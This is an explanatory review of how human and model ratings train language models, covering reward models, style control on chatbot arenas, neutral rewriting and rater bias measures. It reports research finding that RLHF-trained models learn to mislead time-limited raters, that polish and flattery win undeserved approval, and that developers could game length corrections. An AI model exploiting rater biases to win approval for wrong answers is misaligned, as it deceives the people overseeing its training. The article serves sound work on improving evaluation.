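# Rating interfaces and rater training that separate presentation from content

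## How human ratings train a model, and how a rating protocol is judged

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgement. People read a model's answers and mark which ones are better, and further training makes the model produce more answers like those. A rater who cannot easily check an answer may approve a wrong one because it is fluent, confident or neatly formatted, and the training then rewards those qualities. Researchers have tried to limit this by changing how they collect the ratings.

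A *rater* is a person who judges a model's answers, for pay or on request. A *model judge* is a language model that does the same job. The *rating protocol* is the procedure for collecting a judgement: what the screen shows, what the form asks and in what order, the instructions, and the time limit.

### From answers to a trained model

The standard method for training a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early and well-documented example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI picked with a screening test, wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced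 several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

The team used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It was trained to give the higher number to the answer a contractor preferred. In the next step, which involves no people, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

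Human judgement therefore reaches the language model only indirectly, through the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, how a rater with limited time judges it, and how the reward model, imitating that rater, scores it. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. If raters favour polished answers, the reward model learns to do the same, and training then exploits that bias across far more answers than any rater read. In their experiments, raters accepted wrong answers more often after such training than before. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as a guard against an imperfect reward model.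 The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit a flaw in the reward model but does not remove the flaw.

Turning comparisons into scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a strength, r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the stronger answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, as Liu and colleagues note. The scale therefore has no zero point that separates right answers from wrong ones. Lambert writes in the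 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often just the best of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

Suppose two answers make the same false claim and raters pick the more polished one 70% of the time. The formula scores that answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training a model to raise its score will add polish whether or not the claims improve. Nobody can tell from the score alone what produced the difference. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model combines into one score.

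Raters also often disagree. Two of OpenAI's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give about half. Random disagreement tends to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share does not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the method assumes the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many raters recovers the signal. They accept that this is reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are judging and one answer is clearly better. Even then, polish can break the second assumption, because a rater who wants the correct answer may still choose a well-presented wrong one.

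The instructions given to raters also matter. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Much less is known about the rating interface, whose design Lambert calls more art than science because few people have studied how small changes to it affect users.

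### Presentation, content and the halo effect

Liu and colleagues illustrate RLHF with a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings from late 2023. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model gave only an outdated name, Jacob Zuma. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa in full sentences, adding that political offices change hands and that it is worth checking recent sources. The participant rightly preferred the second answer, but the reward model learns only from the record of that choice, which does not show whether the participant chose the answer for its accuracy, length or careful tone.

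An answer's *content* is what it asserts. Its *presentation* consists of features that can change while the claims stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and fluency. For example, two answers might both wrongly name Jacob Zuma as the president of South Africa. One reads "its jacob zuma". The other has a bold heading, "President of South Africa", above the sentence "The president of South Africa is Jacob Zuma." These differ only in presentation, so under a good protocol raters would reject both equally often. The confidence an answer expresses is part of its content when it is meant as information. "Probably Jacob Zuma" makes a weaker claim than "Jacob Zuma", so raters are right to notice the difference.

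The *halo effect* tends to get in the way of rating qualities separately, because an overall impression, or one striking quality, influences the ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920 how people who rated others on separate traits formed a general view of the person as good or poor and let it influence every rating. The effect can also lower ratings, as when clumsy wording reduces a sound answer's score for accuracy.

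PRISM contains hints of such a halo. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants, comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote each answer and its position on the screen. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation. Participants also rated their chosen answer on separate qualities. They rated longer answers as more "factual and informative", but the density of numbers and names, a rough proxy for factual substance, had almost no link to that rating.

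This isn't proof, because nobody varied the length of an answer while holding its claims fixed. The median answer was only 57 words long, so an extra sentence may often have added information. One survey item also covered both "factual" and "informative", so a participant who gave a longer answer credit for being informative may have been right.

### What makes one protocol better than another

Judging a protocol requires a set of answers whose correctness someone has established independently. Three measurements then describe how it performs.

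- The **false approval rate** is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct.
- The **false rejection rate** is the share of correct answers that raters reject.
- **Rater time per judgement** is the time one rater spends on one verdict.

Each rate depends on its denominator. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and raters accept 8 of those 20, the false approval rate is 40%, although wrongly approved answers make up 8% of the batch. When raters compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one, the nearest equivalent is how often they prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. That measure excludes pairs in which both answers are wrong, but those pairs stay in the training data.

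Both rates depend on the protocol as well as the raters. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge a computer program, and counted an approval whenever a rater's stated confidence in the answer was above 50%. A longer time limit or a higher confidence threshold could well have produced different rates. Doubling the time per judgement would also halve the number of judgements a fixed budget can buy.

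A low false approval rate proves little by itself, because a rater can reach zero by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with telling signals from noise, separates two things that the raw rates mix together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. In this picture each answer leaves the rater with a stronger or weaker impression of being correct. Correct answers leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater approves whatever falls above some personal cut-off. *Discrimination* is how far apart the groups lie, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). Willingness to approve is where the cut-off sits. The formula is

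$$d' = z(\text{share of correct answers approved}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers approved})$$

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Take two raters who see the same answers.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Approves correct answers | 90% | 80% |
| Approves wrong answers (false approval) | 50% | 33% |
| Rejects correct answers (false rejection) | 10% | 20% |
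| Discrimination, d′ | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0.84 + 0.44 = 1.28 |

The strict rater accepts a third of the wrong answers instead of half, but also rejects twice as many correct ones. Because d′ is the same for both raters, the strict rater is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two could be the same person before and after a supervisor asked them to be more careful.

Plain percentage accuracy hides this. If half the answers are wrong, the lenient rater gets 70% of verdicts right and the strict rater about 73%. If only a fifth are wrong, the lenient rater gets 82% right and the strict rater 77%. Which rater scores higher therefore depends on the mix of answers, even when neither changes how they judge.

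How strict raters should be depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule. If 80% of answers are correct and both mistakes are equally harmful, a rater should reject an answer only when their impression of it is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a correct one. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, that factor falls to one. A warning that makes raters more suspicious could therefore improve a dataset even if they get no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or make it worse if they were already suspicious enough.

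*Generative AI Literacy Training* (2026) reports a gain in discrimination itself, though on a different task. Intelligence analysts sorted real from AI-generated images before and after a training session. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while their cut-off for calling an image fake shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12. The cut-off needed checking because the session showed 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught the analysts simply to call everything fake. Few studies of rated text allow the same check, because it requires both error rates.

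A rater who catches all ten errors in a small test gets an infinite d′. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. The simple formula for d′ also assumes that raters' impressions of correct answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a change in the cut-off alone can shift d′ slightly.

### People and model judges

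Human ratings are expensive. Lambert treats about $500,000 as one of the smaller contracts for preference data, and notes that the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. To save money, researchers testing a protocol often use model judges instead of people. Their results don't automatically apply to human raters, because models and people respond to presentation differently.

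In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. On a subset of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs, and all five judges are now old models. Still, stripping out the markdown would have corrected a large bias in those four judges and perhaps a very small one in the two people.

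Model judges seem to reward length less than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six model judges with human ratings in two collections and found that all six gave longer answers less credit than people did. In the collection of everyday chatbot use, the judges also gave bold text more credit than people did. Because these differences are relative to people, a judge can still score long answers higher, as three of Soumik's five did, but by a smaller margin than people do. The data were observational, so something that accompanies length may account for part of the gap.

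Using one model to check another can also hide errors that both make. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a test of model judges, relies on human labels because a judge that shared a blind spot with the labelling model would score well on the cases both got wrong. Models are also unreliable substitutes for human participants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran the same experiment with 30 people and with GPT-4o playing the participant, and the model failed to simulate people's behaviour accurately. Several protocols try to manage fatigue, haste and boredom, which have no obvious counterpart in a model judge. A gain among model judges is therefore a reason to run the test on people, but it cannot replace that test.

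### Where the remedies act

Some remedies change the text raters see, by rewriting answers in a neutral style or hiding citations and expressions of confidence. Others change what raters are asked to do, such as scoring correctness apart from style, judging one claim at a time, or comparing two answers instead of scoring one. Raters can also be given more evidence, through a reference answer or a requirement to look at the sources, or be given warnings and training. Statistical corrections are applied after the ratings are collected, to estimate how much of a score came from features such as length.

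## When presentation is a bias and when it is part of the answer

A developer who uses any of these remedies assumes that presentation can be taken out of a judgement without losing what matters. The assumption is safe when raters only judge whether an answer is correct, since a bold heading doesn't make a false statement about South Africa's president true. It is less safe when they choose the better of two answers, because presentation can change what a reader can do with an answer.

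### Lists, length and tone

Two answers to a question about resetting a router might give the same eight steps, one in a paragraph and the other as a numbered list. They differ only in presentation, yet a person following the steps will keep their place more easily in the list. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites similar evidence from research on teaching materials, a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they learned. Those participants were learning from one source instead of choosing between two answers, so the finding applies only loosely here.

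The value of a format also depends on the task. In the French chatbot votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, answers with more code blocks (boxes that set program code apart from ordinary text) had 13% higher odds of winning when the user wanted code, but 6% lower odds when the user wanted a piece of writing.

Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may only repeat itself, or it may differ in content, for example by including an exception that the shorter one leaves out. Shortening an answer tends to remove both repetition and content. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cut training answers with a median length of 1,076 characters to match a set with a median of 143. The cuts also removed clarifying questions, hedges and enumerations, so the experiment could not isolate the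 effect of length.

Tone can matter too. A user might write that their father died last week and ask how to close his bank account. Two replies could list the same documents and steps, one briskly and one gently. A rater can reasonably prefer the gentle reply when the question on the form is which reply is better, but should ignore tone when judging whether the list of documents is right.

Whether a preference for some style counts as bias depends on what the developer wanted raters to judge. A single vote for the better answer combines judgments of content and presentation, which is a reason to ask clinicians, for example, for a safety score as well as a preference.

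### Adjusting the votes afterwards

*Style control* corrects the ranking after the votes are in, without changing the interface, so it takes no extra rater time. It comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, describes the method.

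The ordinary ranking gives each model one Bradley-Terry strength, β. Style control adds one term each for headings, bold text, lists and length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each z measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on one feature, and each γ measures how much that excess helps. The regression estimates the γs and βs together from the votes. The corrected ranking uses only the βs, so it predicts how the models would fare if their answers matched on all four features.

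For length, z is proportional to the gap between the two answers' token counts, L, as a fraction of their total:

$$z_1 \propto \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 before the final rescaling, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The rescaling expresses all four features in standard deviations so their coefficients can be compared.

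Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival and its answers are always longer by that amount, its lead in the formula is 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that lead, and the remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

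The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th on the 2024 leaderboard and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Longer answers also tend to have more lists, so when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111.

Length has remained important, though estimates of its effect vary. *RSI Arena* (2026) applied the same four features to two new sets of votes and estimated the length coefficient at 0.169 in one and 0.394 in the other. The 0.169 estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

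### Model judges, tone and loading time

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had already applied a similar correction to a model judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Their regression has terms for the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. After fitting it, they set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate.

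To see how easily a developer could exploit the judge, they asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and then as concisely as possible. Its verbose answers beat its standard ones 64.3% of the time, and its concise answers beat them 22.9% of the time. The correction narrowed the gap, bringing these win rates to 51.6% and 41.9%. The concise answers still lost more often than not, perhaps because some had left out something useful.

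The correction also raised the scores' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is evidence that the judge came to resemble human voters, whose votes Arena did not yet correct for style, but not that it became better at recognising correct answers.

The correction could itself be exploited. A developer could truncate a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression attributed the poor results to the answers' short length and restored the lost points. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length term to prevent this.

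In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to label each conversation's tone from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is likely because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. If so, correcting for tone would penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

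Correcting for loading time may also penalize better answers, even though loading time isn't part of the answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard whose users tended to prefer the slower answer, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before replying are also slower, and on difficult prompts the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. Correcting for loading time moved the reasoning versions down the ranking, perhaps further than they deserved.

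Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made the uncorrected ranking the default for search-based answers, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began correcting for two more biases in votes collected during ordinary one-to-one chats, one towards the model on the left of the screen and the other towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. The correction for position is easy to defend, because an answer's place on the screen doesn't affect its quality.

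### The Compar:IA votes

The most detailed test of style control uses votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arena's users are unpaid and need no account, and that many come from schools and universities. Zilinskas and colleagues took 137,293 non-tie votes from French-language conversations and reconstructed the exact text each user saw when voting. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of these votes and 116 models.

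They fitted each formatting feature alone, then all five together, and finally added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Every version also included a term for each model's strength. Each figure is the change in an answer's odds of winning for each standard deviation by which it exceeded the other answer on that feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
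|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

In an even contest, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 11% higher odds raise it to about 53%. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, but the smaller sample does not explain the drop for bold text. On those same votes, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds before the researchers controlled for length and language. Lists lost nearly all their apparent effect because answers with many lists also tend to be long and to contain bold text and headings.

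In the full analysis, length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Variety of vocabulary had the largest positive association, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the share of different words within each run of 50. It is hard to tell whether this counts as presentation, because a varied vocabulary may reflect fluency, but an answer that covers more material also needs more technical terms.

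In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% after two or more. Perhaps people rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Correcting for everything at once moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control, and switching it on in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

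To test whether such a jump corrects a mistake, the researchers compared the raw and corrected rankings with seven benchmarks that involve no human votes. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, and the full correction lowered it on six. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full correction.

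None of the differences on these benchmarks was statistically clear, and several of the benchmarks covered only 10 to 17 of the models. The comparison with the Epoch index left out GPT-5.3, so it provides no evidence about the most striking change. The results don't support the idea that style control uncovers the more capable models, though they don't prove that it makes a ranking worse. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

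### Why the votes cannot settle the question

Suppose one group of raters always votes for the longer answer, while another ignores length and votes for the answer that covers more of what they asked. If covering more takes more words, the two groups could cast nearly identical votes, and the regression would produce nearly the same length coefficient for both. Subtracting the length effect would remove a bias from the first group's ranking but make the second group's ranking less accurate.

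In the Compar:IA data, models' use of bold text, lists and headings had a correlation of 0.60 with their raw ratings. The formatting may have won votes, or stronger models may organise their answers better. Estimating a separate strength for each model accounts for stable differences between models, but a model's longer answers may still be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right.

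A researcher can narrow the gap by measuring quality and adding it to the regression. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) does this with 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using a model judge, GLM 5.2, to score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most. With everything else equal, an answer scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of votes. But at the same accuracy score, an answer one standard deviation longer still won 60% of the time, slightly more than the 57% for an answer scoring 10 over one scoring 7.

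This makes it less likely that long answers win only because they are more accurate. The remaining preference for length may not be a bias, since an answer can be more complete or easier to follow without being more accurate. The accuracy scores also contain errors. When Fradkin and colleagues grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second model judge agreed with the first on an estimated 81% of answers. Differences in accuracy that the scores missed could still show up in the regression as an effect of length.

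They also found that people prefer different formatting. For a user with average tastes, an answer with a table beat an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the version without the table. For emoji, 46% had the opposite preference from the average user. Style control subtracts a single average taste from everyone's votes, so it can't produce the ranking that each user would have made with style set aside.

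Even a perfect correction of this kind would adjust only a model's average score. It would not identify which votes went to a wrong answer because of its polish, so the false approval rate would not change.

### What an experiment would need

Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies an answer's presentation but keeps its claims fixed. Researchers would prepare two versions of each answer, have someone confirm that both make the same claims, and show each rater one of them at random. They could make the second version by rewriting the answer in a neutral style.

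A test meant only to show whether bold text wins votes could be small. Distinguishing a true 54% preference from an even split takes roughly 1,000 votes, and a 53% preference takes 2,000 to 3,000. Compar:IA had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

To find out whether the preference is a bias, researchers would also need to include some wrong answers and ask raters to judge correctness as well as say which answer they preferred. If bold text made raters approve more answers, both right and wrong, it would have shifted their cut-off. If it made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, d′ would fall. To test whether a list is useful, researchers could count the mistakes people make when following its steps. Length would remain the hardest feature to vary on its own, because cutting words often cuts content.

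LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown. No large arena appears to have published one, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. Soumik compared plain and formatted versions of the same content, but the part with human raters was too small to be conclusive.

The closest larger test is in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), where human raters compared scientists' texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. Raters tended to favour the paraphrases for clarity and excitement but disagreed about trustworthiness, with some clearly preferring the originals and others strongly preferring the paraphrases. Because a paraphrase changes wording, rhythm and structure together, the comparison can't show which of these caused the preferences. Preferring the clearer text may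 also be sound judgment.

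## Rewriting answers in a neutral style before raters see them

Neutral rewriting changes what raters read, whereas style control corrects the vote totals afterwards. A person or a model rewrites both answers in the same format and tone and at roughly the same length. Someone checks that each rewrite still makes the original's claims, and raters then compare the rewrites without seeing the originals. The lengths can only roughly match, because an answer with ten claims won't fit in the space of an answer with four unless the rewriter cuts some claims.

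### An error that survives and an error that disappears

Suppose a user asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and which of its astronauts walked there.

| | Original | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | **One Giant Leap!** Apollo 11 touched down on 20 July 1969, and Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins all walked on the Moon! | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins walked on the Moon. |
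| Answer B | 20 july 1996. armstrong + aldrin walked, collins stayed in orbit | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon. Michael Collins stayed in orbit. |

Each original contains one error. Answer A says Collins walked on the Moon, which he never did. The rewrite keeps this error but removes the heading and exclamation marks, so a rater can judge it without them. In answer B, the rewriter took "1996" for a typo and changed it to 1969. Raters who know the history will now choose the rewrite of B. They will be right about the text they see, but the training data will record a win for the original, which has the wrong year.

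Models correct errors without being asked when they rewrite text. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when told to change something else. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has to include the instruction "do NOT fix errors" in its prompt for putting maths solutions into textbook format.

A checker therefore has to determine whether the rewrite makes the same claims as the original, including the false ones. Someone who only looked for mistakes would pass the rewrite of B. It is safer to list the claims in the original, find each one in the rewrite, and then look for any new claims.

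The checker also needs to know the subject. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people reviewed a model's revisions of requirements they had written. They reported factual or logical errors in 7 of 130 revisions, and experienced participants reported six of those seven. In 43% of cases, they said the model had correctly added something they had left out. These additions were welcome because the revisions were meant to improve the text, but in a rating protocol each one would give an answer credit for a point missing from the original.

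Changes in certainty are harder to spot. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how a model's paraphrase can alter the stated confidence of a scientific finding. Its 129 participants saw two versions of a claim side by side and marked the more confident one. A developer could add the same question to a claim check, because a rewrite that turns "may cause" into "causes" changes the content.

Questions with short answers allow a stricter version of this method. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) prompts a model to write two responses that are identical except for the words that give the answer, and to enclose those words in tags. The model must then confirm that everything outside the tags matches. This suits a question such as whether a statement is true, but not a page of advice in which every sentence makes claims.

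### Restyling answers for human experts

Researchers who ask experts to compare AI and human work often restyle the work so the experts can't tell which is which. In *AI in the Hot Seat* (Cicek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), seven chatbots and five early-career cardiologists answered questions about 12 simulated emergencies during heart attack treatment. A cardiologist then edited the chatbots' answers to match the physicians' style, removing formatting, disclaimers and conversational filler. Thirty experienced cardiologists scored all the answers, believing that 12 trainees had written them.

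ChatGPT averaged 87.4 points out of 120 and the physicians 80.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.00 to 13.37, so even a small boost from the editing could explain why the difference was statistically significant. Cicek and colleagues report that the editor did not add, delete or correct any clinical information, but they accept that the editing may have changed tone or emphasis. Nobody scored the unedited answers, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Removing disclaimers may also have changed the content, if some of them indicated how far to trust the advice.

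Lighter editing can fail to hide the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) removed only giveaway sentences, such as "I am an artificial intelligence", from ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Three doctors compared these answers with physicians' answers and identified the chatbot's in at least 69 of the 70 cases. The chatbot's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against the physicians' 77, which may have helped the doctors tell them apart. The doctors preferred the physicians' answers almost every time, but the researchers acknowledge that recognising the source may have biased them.

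*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the method more completely. Experts and a model wrote research proposals to a common template, and a model then rewrote all of them in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si read every human proposal to check that the rewrite had kept its content, but the paper describes no such check for the AI proposals. Seventy-nine expert reviewers then judged the AI ideas more novel than the human ones.

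That judgement did not hold up well. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of them. The common style had kept reviewers of the written ideas from recognising the source, but it gave them no new evidence about whether an idea would work. A rater comparing two neutral answers on an unfamiliar subject has the same difficulty.

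These studies restyle text for blinding, and such studies don't usually measure what the restyling did to the scores.

### Why rewriting only one side misleads

In the cardiology study, the editor edited the chatbots' answers but not the physicians', so any side effect of the editing affected only the chatbots' answers. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this problem using reward models, where they could measure it.

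They took film reviews and added typing errors to those that began with a vowel. A reward model has no reason to care about a review's first letter, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be about zero. One misspelled review, y, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel and fixed the spelling as well, and this version, y′, scored −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite makes the vowel look costly:

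$$R(y) - R(y') = -7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$$

The remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote y′ so that it began with a vowel again, and this version, y″, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6:

$$R(y'') - R(y') = -5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$$

The rewriter has now processed both texts, so its spelling corrections cancel out. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors to the reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

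The errors cancel only if two assumptions hold. First, the rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it must fix as many typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. Second, those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature under study. Even then, the errors cancel only on average over many texts. This is enough to measure a reward model's bias, but it does not ensure that any single rewrite is faithful.

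For human raters, the equivalent remedy is to rewrite both answers. If the rewriter makes both slightly more formal, neither gains an advantage. But if the rewriter carelessly corrects errors too, an answer with five errors can gain more than an answer with one.

### What rewriting does to model judges and reward models

Reber and colleagues also used the double rewrite to re-examine length bias. In a simple comparison, several leading reward models scored long answers much higher than short ones. The estimated effect of length was far smaller when the researchers compared two rewrites of the same answer, which suggests that much of the apparent bias came from other differences between long and short answers.

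*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same technique to compare models with people. GPT-4o produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models disagreed with that vote in 39.4% of cases on average. Three model judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

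For lists, by contrast, the reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people favoured it about as often. Soumik's two annotators had only slightly preferred markdown. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting.

Some of their rewrites also changed the claims. In their example of added length, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise added details about jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. A person who preferred the longer version may have wanted those details. Vagueness is even harder to treat as presentation, because a vague answer contains less information.

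Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the rewrites to train the reward models further, on extra pairs in which a normal answer was preferred to a rejected answer that GPT-4o had made longer, vaguer or otherwise worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The training overcorrected for lists, where disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's taste. This approach needs no change to the rating interface, but the developer must decide in advance which features are faults.

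Rewriting also reduces *self-preference*, a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points after another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both sets of answers in an "attractive" style. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a humorous style cut it from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

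Neither style was neutral, so the rewriting probably helped because it gave both answers the same style. The remaining excess may reflect a preference for the content of the judge's own answers, as Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest, or traces of style that the rewriting missed. Their evidence that the rewriting preserved meaning is weak. They converted the texts into numerical representations of meaning and showed on a plot that originals and rewrites overlapped, but changing 1996 to 1969 in a text would hardly move its point on such a plot.

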